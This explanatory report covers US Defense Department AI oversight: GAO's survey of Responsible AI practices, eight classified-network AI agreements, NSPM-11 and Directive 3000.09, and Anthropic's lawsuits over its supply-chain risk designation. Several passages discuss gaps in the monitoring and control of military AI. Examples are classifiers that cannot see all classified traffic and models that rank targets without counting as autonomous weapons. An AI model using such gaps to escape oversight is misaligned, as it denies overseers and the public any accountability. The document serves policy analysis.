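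- **Equitable.** The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable.** Staff understand the technology, and its data, methods and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable.** Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness for those uses.
- **Governable.** Staff can detect unintended behavior and shut down a system that shows it.

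The principles suit a program that spots tanks in satellite images better than a chatbot, whose uses nobody defines in advance.

In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense called the department's approach to applying the principles "Responsible AI" and set out six tenets to guide the work. They cover governance, troops' trust in the AI they use, buying and maintaining systems, written requirements, cooperation with allies and other partners, and the workforce. A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each one to an office. According to the plan, people would adopt AI sooner if they trusted it.

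The tenets were never binding rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, said they come from a memo rather than a department instruction, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that kept the term "Responsible AI" but changed its meaning. According to GAO's summary, it now involves using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth also made a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it, set new deadlines for AI development, and told the department to measure how new AI tools affect its missions. The strategy is also the basis for the "any lawful use" term in the Pentagon's contracts with suppliers.

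The earlier guidance covered what the department should do before and after it deployed AI, while Hegseth's addition covers what suppliers may forbid. The two are compatible, since the Pentagon could test and monitor a model that came with no supplier restrictions. GAO still describes Responsible AI as the way the department carries out its 2020 principles, so the older commitments formally remain in place. But in a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth said the national security risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", NPR reported.

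### The AI office's lower reporting line

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) both leads AI adoption and oversees Responsible AI. Until August 2025, its chief reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-ranking official. The Pentagon then moved the office under Emil Michael, the chief technology officer and Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

The move put another official between the AI chief and the department's leaders. That could matter if, for example, the AI chief wanted the Army or Navy to delay a system that had not passed its tests, because an under secretary for research does not command either service. Michael is also one of the most enthusiastic promoters of GenAI.mil. The conflict between promoting AI and checking it predates the move, though, because the 2022 plan had already given CDAO both jobs. Placing the office with the department's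 research staff may help it build and test tools faster.

### The survey

From June 12 to August 14, 2025, GAO surveyed ten Defense Department components about one AI use each. It chose the Pentagon's five military services (Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps), two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Their uses included recognizing targets automatically, processing surveillance, supporting tactical decisions and running AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and NPR reported the results.

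| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Governance | All ten had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said their use had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
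| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |

The answers about requirements are probably the most worrying. In Pentagon purchasing, a requirement is a written statement of what a system must do. If no requirement mentions monitoring or a way to shut the system down, the contractor has little reason to build either, and testers have no standard to test against. The four systems may still be safe, because weapons also go through legal reviews and ordinary military testing. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may also explain why three officials did not know about monitoring.

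NPR led its account of the survey with the six officials who had identified risks. Their answer is arguably more reassuring than that of the four who had found none, since any AI system used in combat or intelligence carries some risk and the six officials' teams had at least looked for it. The other four may have had simpler systems or may not have looked very hard.

Some components also described practical obstacles. A Marine Corps official said the department's Responsible AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment, and an Air Force official said suppliers did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms behind their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes GAO's report. Both problems are likely to grow as the Pentagon installs commercial frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

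### The council and the empty posts

The services and agencies are supposed to exchange information through the Responsible AI Working Council, but CDAO officials admitted that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk.

Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they had during those months. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn how others had set up their oversight while building its own. The council has met again since, but it has no charter that defines who does what or how often it must meet. GAO warned that the council "is at risk of lapsing again".

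The Responsible AI Division, the part of CDAO that supplies guidance and testing tools, has a similar problem. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 only three were filled, and CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring that followed the August 2025 move. Three people cannot review hundreds of AI projects in detail, although the 2022 plan left most of the work to the components.

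By April 2026, nearly four years after the plan came out, CDAO's records showed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished. The Pentagon had aimed to complete 56% of them by the end of fiscal year 2024, 76% by 2025 and 84% by 2026, according to *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), from the government accountability site Bureaucracy Times. With about 55% complete, the department was still just short of its September 2024 target. CDAO counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether they made AI systems more trustworthy, so even a higher completion rate would have been little evidence of safety.

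### What ten uses can and cannot establish

GAO cautioned that its results do not generalize to the whole department, so the 40% of reviewed uses that lacked requirements matching the tenets is not an estimate for all Pentagon AI projects. GAO did not select the ten uses at random, and even if it had, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The answers also came from officials describing their own projects.

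No one knows how many AI projects the Pentagon has, either. CDAO officials counted 378 AI uses in February 2026 but told GAO that the real number was probably higher. It almost certainly is, since VA, which has far fewer people, listed 367 in its 2025 inventory. The Pentagon is exempt from OMB's inventory, so even this rough total would have been hard for the public to get without GAO.

The survey also provides almost no information about everyday use of frontier models. It closed nearly four months before GenAI.mil opened and five months before Hegseth's new strategy. GAO updated its descriptions of the ten uses through March 2026, but the survey answers were 14 months old when it published them. More fundamentally, GAO asked about projects, each with a team and a purpose, and answers about ten projects can't show what more than a million users typed into GenAI.mil. Auditors would have to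 sample prompts and outputs to find that out.

The survey can still show that some gaps exist. Ten important components of the department took part, and some had no matching requirements or no clear plan for monitoring, even for a use that GAO was examining. The findings about the council, the vacancies and the unfinished plan are stronger because they come from CDAO's own officials and records rather than from the sample.

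### The recommendations and the inspector general's follow-up

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed by email to do both. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither by October 22, and the department did not answer NPR's question about when it would. A charter could take a few weeks to write, so it will be an early test of whether the Pentagon intends to act. The staffing recommendation is harder to carry out, especially because the officials in charge do not expect to hire.

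The Pentagon has carried out only some of GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. In 2022 GAO made seven recommendations about the department's AI strategy and how its offices collaborate, and the Pentagon has since adopted an annual process for deciding whether to update the strategy. In 2023 GAO asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and promised to label AI jobs in its personnel system by September 2026, but said it needed more money. As of September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the older recommendations on collaboration and the workforce.

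The DoW Office of Inspector General is also checking on past advice. Its *Project Announcement* (2026) opened a "Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations" on June 29, 2026. The one-sentence notice does not identify the recommendations. They probably include one from an earlier review of how CDAO governs and buys AI, DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...*, whose project number has the same office code. When that review was published, inspectors had already closed one of its two recommendations to the AI chief. The other was only "resolved", meaning managers had agreed to act or proposed a fix.

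Unlike an email agreeing with GAO, a follow-up can show whether CDAO did what it promised, because inspectors verify a correction before they close a recommendation. However, the inspector general has not announced a completion date, and the earlier recommendations predate GenAI.mil.

### Reports to Congress drafted with AI

Pentagon staff also use frontier models to write some of the reports that Congress uses to oversee the department. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites GAO figures showing that the number of required reports rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Officials often read the annual defense act line by line to find new requirements, and it can take three to six months to identify them and assign each one to a team, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Some of the reports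 are due within a year.

At a Hudson Institute event in June 2026, Michael described loading "all the papers" into an AI tool and having it draft an annual report in five hours instead of 200. Earlier that year, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said he had asked a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report to Congress, and that about a week later they told him it was the best one they had written in five years.

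In the remarks Rogelberg quotes, neither official named the report or gave evidence of its quality. Michael's figures sound like a rough estimate, and he did not say whether the five hours included checking the draft. Glassman's praise came from the people who produced the report.

The department could still save about 273,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 130 full-time employees, if all 1,400 reports took 195 fewer hours each. That is a tiny part of the Pentagon's workforce, but it would matter a great deal to the small teams that write the reports. Congress could also benefit if reports arrived on time. According to Hale, Michael also argued that many required reports are repetitive, expensive and read by few people. He may well be right, but in that case it would be better for Congress to drop some of them.

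AI errors are dangerous in the reports that people do read. A committee may use a report to decide whether to fund a weapon or hold a hearing, and its staff often cannot see the underlying data. If a model changes a test result or leaves out a failed trial, the error will not stand out in the official document. Large organizations with professional reviewers have missed such errors. For example, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on business use of AI whose case studies contained many AI-generated errors and false claims.

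People also make mistakes in these reports, and tired staff copying last year's text may make many. But some of the 200 hours presumably went into calling program offices, asking why figures disagreed and finding out what had changed. A model that only receives the existing papers will tend to repeat their errors. This is a particular concern at the Pentagon, which has never passed a full financial audit. Drafting by hand also forces at least one official to learn the subject, who can then answer a committee's questions.

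The department could reduce the risk and keep most of the time savings. If staff spent 40 of the saved hours tracing each figure and factual claim to its source, they would still finish in less than a quarter of the original time. They could send the committee a list of these sources with the report, say which sections a model drafted, and name the official who checked them. Congress could also require this when it requests a report, starting with those on weapons tests, spending and the safety of AI systems.

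## The 2026 agreements for classified networks

GenAI.mil, which Pentagon staff use to draft some of those reports, began as a platform for unclassified work. On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to put frontier AI on its classified networks, where most of OMB's rules do not apply.

### What the Pentagon announced

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a five-paragraph press release, names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is included because it now contains xAI. The companies will supply their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". The Pentagon expects the tools to combine data, improve troops' understanding of a situation and "augment warfighter decision-making".

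Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the eight companies as a mix of proprietary model providers, open-source model providers and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, DefenseScoop reported. Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup, had not publicly released any model before the announcement.

A Pentagon spokesperson said some companies were under contract and others were still finalizing details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department gave no prices or start dates. It also did not answer DefenseScoop's questions, so it was unclear whether all eight companies already had full authorization to operate on the networks. The contracts, planned missions and any test results were not published.

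Use of AI on classified networks may spread well beyond specialists. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, said the department wanted to extend GenAI.mil itself to both classified levels, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. Analysts and planners would then have a general chatbot for classified work, and auditors would face the same difficulty as VA's inspectors.

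### Terms that are publicly known

OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on February 28 and added language on surveillance two days later. The Information, a technology news site, reported Google's terms, citing an unnamed source. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the main clauses. Google had not confirmed the deal at first, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, though a source later confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios. The only description of xAI's terms is a brief report in Fortune (2026) that the company had agreed to terms similar to Google's.

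| Subject | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | Reportedly similar |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The model "should not be used for" them, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control | Wording not public |
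| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including with purchased personal data | The model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | Wording not public |
| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | Not public |

Fortune also counts OpenAI among the companies with similar terms, whereas Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* calls Google's contract more permissive. Both can be right, because the permitted uses are nearly the same, but OpenAI says it controls the filters between the user and the model, while Google reportedly agreed to change its filters on request.

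Google's main restriction is also ambiguous. The phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" comes at the end of a clause that covers both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the phrase applies to both, the clause might permit mass surveillance as long as a person supervises it. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized the restrictions as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

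These terms may not be current. OpenAI's wording predates the May announcement, and neither side has said publicly whether the May agreement changed it.

### Repeating the law or adding a limit

A contract clause that follows existing law forbids only what the government is already barred from doing. It can still be useful, because a supplier can end the contract over a violation without waiting for a prosecutor or plaintiff to act. But if the underlying rule is relaxed, the clause may become weaker too. An independent limit forbids something the law allows. Anthropic wanted independent limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its refusal to give them up led to the lawsuits described in the next section.

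OpenAI's weapons clause mostly follows existing law. If a commander wanted a model to direct drones that choose their own targets, the clause would forbid this only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgment, but the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that this does not have to mean manual control of each attack. The commander could therefore argue that the clause does not apply.

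Besides the clause, OpenAI says it provides its models only through the cloud and will not install them on drones or other devices in the field. It also runs classifiers, programs that screen for prohibited uses, and assigns engineers and researchers with security clearances to the project. These measures would make it hard to run the model inside a weapon. It is less clear that they would prevent its use in targeting, because a model in a data center can still rank targets for a weapon elsewhere. OpenAI has not said how much classified traffic its staff or classifiers can monitor.

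The surveillance language that OpenAI added in March comes closer to an independent limit because it rules out deliberate tracking of Americans with commercially acquired personal data, which the government often treats as lawful to buy. Because the language uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it may not cover information about Americans that the military collects while looking for something else.

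OpenAI also says that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes cannot weaken it. The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence about testing gives the date of the weapons directive, January 25, 2023, but the clause on human control has no date, and a court could read "Department policy" as whatever policy applies when the model is used. That uncertainty began to matter in June, when President Trump ordered a new version of the directive.

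### Rules for national security systems

The Biden administration wrote a separate set of rules for AI on these networks in October 2024. National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) stressed civil rights and privacy. An accompanying framework banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess the risks of high-impact AI and inventory it every year.

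On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum does not name the framework, but the Biden administration issued the framework under NSM-25, so it was almost certainly rescinded too. The old rules were still formally in force when the Pentagon announced its eight agreements five weeks before the memorandum.

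NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to adopt AI quickly, adapt commercial products, make sure that AI is reliable and controllable, and respect civil liberties. It holds commanders and agency heads accountable for the last of these but does not give them a procedure. More detailed rules were supposed to follow:

- **By September 3, 2026:** a policy on AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and an updated directive on autonomous weapons.
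- **By October 3, 2026:** standard methods for testing national security AI, for White House officials to review.

The policy on national security systems could restore some of what the framework required. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, must include reporting requirements in the policy and keep it as close to M-25-21 as is "appropriate". If they applied the seven minimum practices in full, a chatbot on a classified network would be tested and monitored much like a civilian one. But NSPM-11 does not require them to publish the policy.

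The administration criticizes NSM-25 for having "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center objects, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, that the new memorandum tells agencies to protect rights but gives them little idea how. The objection is fair based on the published text, though the annex and later policies may be more specific. A companion memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (White House, 2026), sets cybersecurity requirements for national security systems, but good security does little to stop authorized users from misusing a model.

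### Contract terms after the January strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy had already given the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called such language highly unusual.

NSPM-11 goes further by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, highlights that instruction. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The published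 memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its contract lets it update its classifiers and gives it full discretion over its safety measures. A stricter classifier might block requests that previously worked, which could count as degrading the system. If OpenAI needs approval for such updates, it has less control than it described in February. Neither party has published an amended contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have resolved the conflict.

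### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, is the most specific of the published rules. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

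The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. A person can exercise judgment by studying the area, deciding that a weapon is suitable and launching it. The weapon may then find and attack targets by itself. The person must also decide that its use will comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Tan (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that whether a weapon needs the senior review depends on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once someone activates it, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets a person has selected. A language model that reads intelligence reports and proposes 50 targets to an officer is not a weapon, so it fits neither category. If the officer approves all 50 and crews fire ordinary missiles,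 the strike could involve no autonomous weapon, even though the model did most of the selecting.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, proposes closing this gap by treating the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. One concern is that such a broad definition would send every map and database through a review meant for lethal drones. But the existing distinction depends heavily on how carefully the officer checks each target. On September 16, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

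The update that NSPM-11 ordered was due on September 3, but there was no public sign of it by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could endanger American troops and allies if it shortened testing or weakened human judgment, and asked for answers by June 26. He also argued that weaker reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

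### Military uses on the public record

The best-documented use of AI on classified networks involves Anthropic, which is not part of the May agreements. Breaking Defense and DefenseScoop reported that its model Claude was running on those networks as part of Maven, a Palantir toolkit. Axios found that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models while the two fought in court. Breaking Defense also mentioned reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cyberattack capabilities.

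Much less is known about what the models contributed to any operation. Critics have linked military AI to the 2026 war with Iran, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Pentagon had expanded its AI use as part of it. But Claude's presence in a toolkit does not show that it chose a target or that a person relied on its answer. To establish either, investigators would need the prompts, outputs and approval records for a particular strike, none of which the Pentagon has released.

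### The letters from Senator Warren

Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth on March 23, 2026, about the dispute with Anthropic and the need for limits on military AI. She wrote again on July 6 because, in her account, the department had given no details of its contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. The ten questions in Warren (2026) fall into a few groups:

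- **Contracts.** What are the full terms with each of the eight companies, and how do they differ? Did the Pentagon offer any of them terms that it had denied Anthropic?
- **Suppliers.** How did the department choose the companies, and why did it include Reflection?
- **Weapons.** How does it decide what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is? Does it use AI to select targets, and how does it check the results?
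- **Surveillance.** Does it use AI to analyze bulk data about Americans, including data it buys?
- **Testing.** How does it compare the accuracy of different companies' models, and how does it choose one for a particular task?

The questions on weapons and testing are probably the most useful, because an account of how the Pentagon checks targets would show whether anyone catches the errors, while a contract would show only what it may do with a model. Some of the other questions are easier to answer safely. For example, the Pentagon could say whether all eight contracts use the same wording without revealing anything about an operation.

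Warren gave the Pentagon until July 20 to reply, and it is unclear whether it did. She asked for unclassified answers "to the maximum extent practicable", so a reply could be classified. As a minority member, she could not compel an answer. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that she had also called for hearings after NSPM-11, but Republicans chair the Senate's committees and set their agendas.

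### What committees can learn in closed session

The armed services committees have subpoena and funding powers, and they can also question officials about classified programs in a secure room. Warren can ask the same questions in her committee's closed hearings, but she cannot publish the classified answers.

The Pentagon must give the committees some information without being asked. It has to notify them within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain why it made the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Through 2029, it must also send them a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. That report could easily omit the model that proposed 50 targets, because an officer approved each one.

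The Pentagon plans to bring frontier models into special access programs, which have their own reporting law. The department generally must notify the defense committees and wait 30 days before starting such a program. For the most sensitive programs, the Secretary may limit some information to each committee's chair and senior minority member. The House and Senate intelligence committees could also ask how the NSA uses Mythos, even though the Pentagon's May announcement did not cover it.

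A briefing tells Congress much less than an audit would. Suppose an officer tells a committee that a model identifies military vehicles correctly 95% of the time. To judge that figure, members would need to know which images the testers used, how many of the errors were civilian cars, whether the military has since changed the model, and how often analysts overrule it. Because of the need-to-know rule, even an aide with a top secret clearance may lack access to the program. The few committee staff who do have access also cover budgets, ships and personnel, and they usually have no copy of the model to test.

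The committees could ask GAO or an inspector general to do the technical work. That would take time (GAO's review of the Pentagon's AI safeguards took two years), and the Secretary can stop some inspector general audits. The supplier's engineers with security clearances may understand the model much better than any committee, but they work under contract with the agency that Congress is trying to oversee.

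### The Pentagon's case

The May press release gives no reason for keeping the contracts secret. Secrecy makes sense for operational details, because an adversary who knew which model processed which intelligence could try to deceive it or attack its supplier. Prices and technical plans may also be trade secrets. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson similarly declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. These reasons apply much less to the clauses on permitted use. OpenAI has published its version of them, including surveillance language that the Pentagon helped write, apparently without harming any mission.

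The argument for several suppliers is stronger, because a military that relies on one company could lose an important tool if that company failed, raised its prices or withdrew. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called avoiding dependence on a single supplier a priority, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Former Pentagon adviser Lauren Kahn told DefenseScoop that people who can compare models will learn faster where each one fails, though she also wanted training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Having eight suppliers also weakens each one's bargaining position. Warren suspects that this was part of the purpose, and that the Pentagon used the new deals to pressure Anthropic.

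The administration's main argument against supplier limits is that officials accountable to voters should decide how the military uses AI. NSPM-11 traces military accountability from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company as they can a President. Supplier limits could also be dangerous if a model refused a lawful request during a battle or a company changed its policy during a war.

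Critics can accept most of that and still object that "lawful" is a weak limit where Congress has passed few laws. No statute forbids lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can revise the directive that governs them. Congress could write the limits itself, which would answer the complaint about unelected companies. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions on military AI that emphasize human judgment while largely endorsing autonomous weapons.

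## Anthropic's lawsuits against the Department of War

Anthropic was supplying Claude to the military before the May agreements but would not accept the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars its products from covered government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California on August 27 and losing in Washington on September 25. It has asked the full Washington court to rehear the case.

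### The two limits Anthropic kept

Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the evidence suggests they were satisfied with it. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

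The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work with a looser usage policy than the commercial product. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself would identify a target and launch the strike.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two.

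Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Better models might eventually resolve the concern about weapons, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

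### The ultimatum and the designations

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

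The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in his own post and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

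GSA quickly suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Within days the Treasury, Veterans Affairs and other civilian agencies had taken similar steps, although none of them had reported a security problem with the model.

Michael then wrote a four-page memorandum, dated March 2, to justify the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an "approval role" in operations, and criticized the department in the press. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

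Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two overlapping laws that let the government exclude suppliers. Some of the differences between them mattered a great deal.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
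|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the government may protect | The Pentagon's national security systems | Covered information technology in any agency |
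| What officials must find | Exclusion is necessary and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | Officials must notify congressional committees | The supplier may respond first, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

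Congress passed the older law, Section 3252, after concluding in 2010 that the global market for information technology had left the Pentagon open to attack. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Just Security, a legal affairs website, found no public record of an earlier designation under Section 3252, though the Pentagon does not have to disclose such designations. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

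Section 3252 also limits judicial review, but the legal publication Lawfare argued early on that this limit would not protect actions beyond what the statute allows. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. The California suit challenged the Section 3252 designation, the President's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, while the Washington petition challenged the exclusion under Section 4713.

Justice Department lawyers described the Section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and could use it under a general license to write software for a national security system. If the Pentagon wanted to stop that last use, it would have to tell contractors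 separately.

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government actions challenged before her while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. On April 8, the Washington judges refused to suspend the other exclusion. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

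### The California ruling, claim by claim

Lin issued her final ruling without a trial because the two sides agreed on the important facts.

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The government punished Anthropic for its speech (First Amendment) | Anthropic won |
| The government gave it no chance to respond beforehand (Fifth Amendment) | Anthropic won |
| The designation and the ban on contractors were unlawful and arbitrary (Administrative Procedure Act) | Anthropic won |
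| Agencies cut off Claude without legal authority (5 U.S.C. 558) | Anthropic won against most agencies, but not those that had done nothing or taken only temporary steps |
| The President's order exceeded his powers (separation of powers) | The government won |

Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not accept this, because Anthropic had imposed the same two limits for two years while the Pentagon vetted and praised it.

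Amodei's statement of February 26 complicates this finding because it both criticized the Pentagon's position and rejected its terms. The government acted a day later, so the timing alone cannot show whether it was responding to the criticism or the rejection. The insults are better evidence of retaliation, as is the fact that the order also covered agencies with no military role.

**Notice.** Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it saw the factual case for the designation only after it sued. Lin thought Anthropic could have corrected a basic error if it had been given an earlier chance to respond. Anthropic's declarations explained that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before approving. The government did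 not dispute this, but argued that a future model might contain a hidden flaw. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in that respect than other companies' models.

On the designation, Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, and that the statute did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon admitted procedural errors, and its records did not show which less intrusive measures it had considered. Lin also pointed to conduct that made little sense if officials considered Anthropic a saboteur. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, Michael had kept negotiating, and the White House later discussed working with the company on Mythos.

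The judge set aside the Pentagon's actions and issued an injunction, but stressed that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### The appeals court ruling and the dissent

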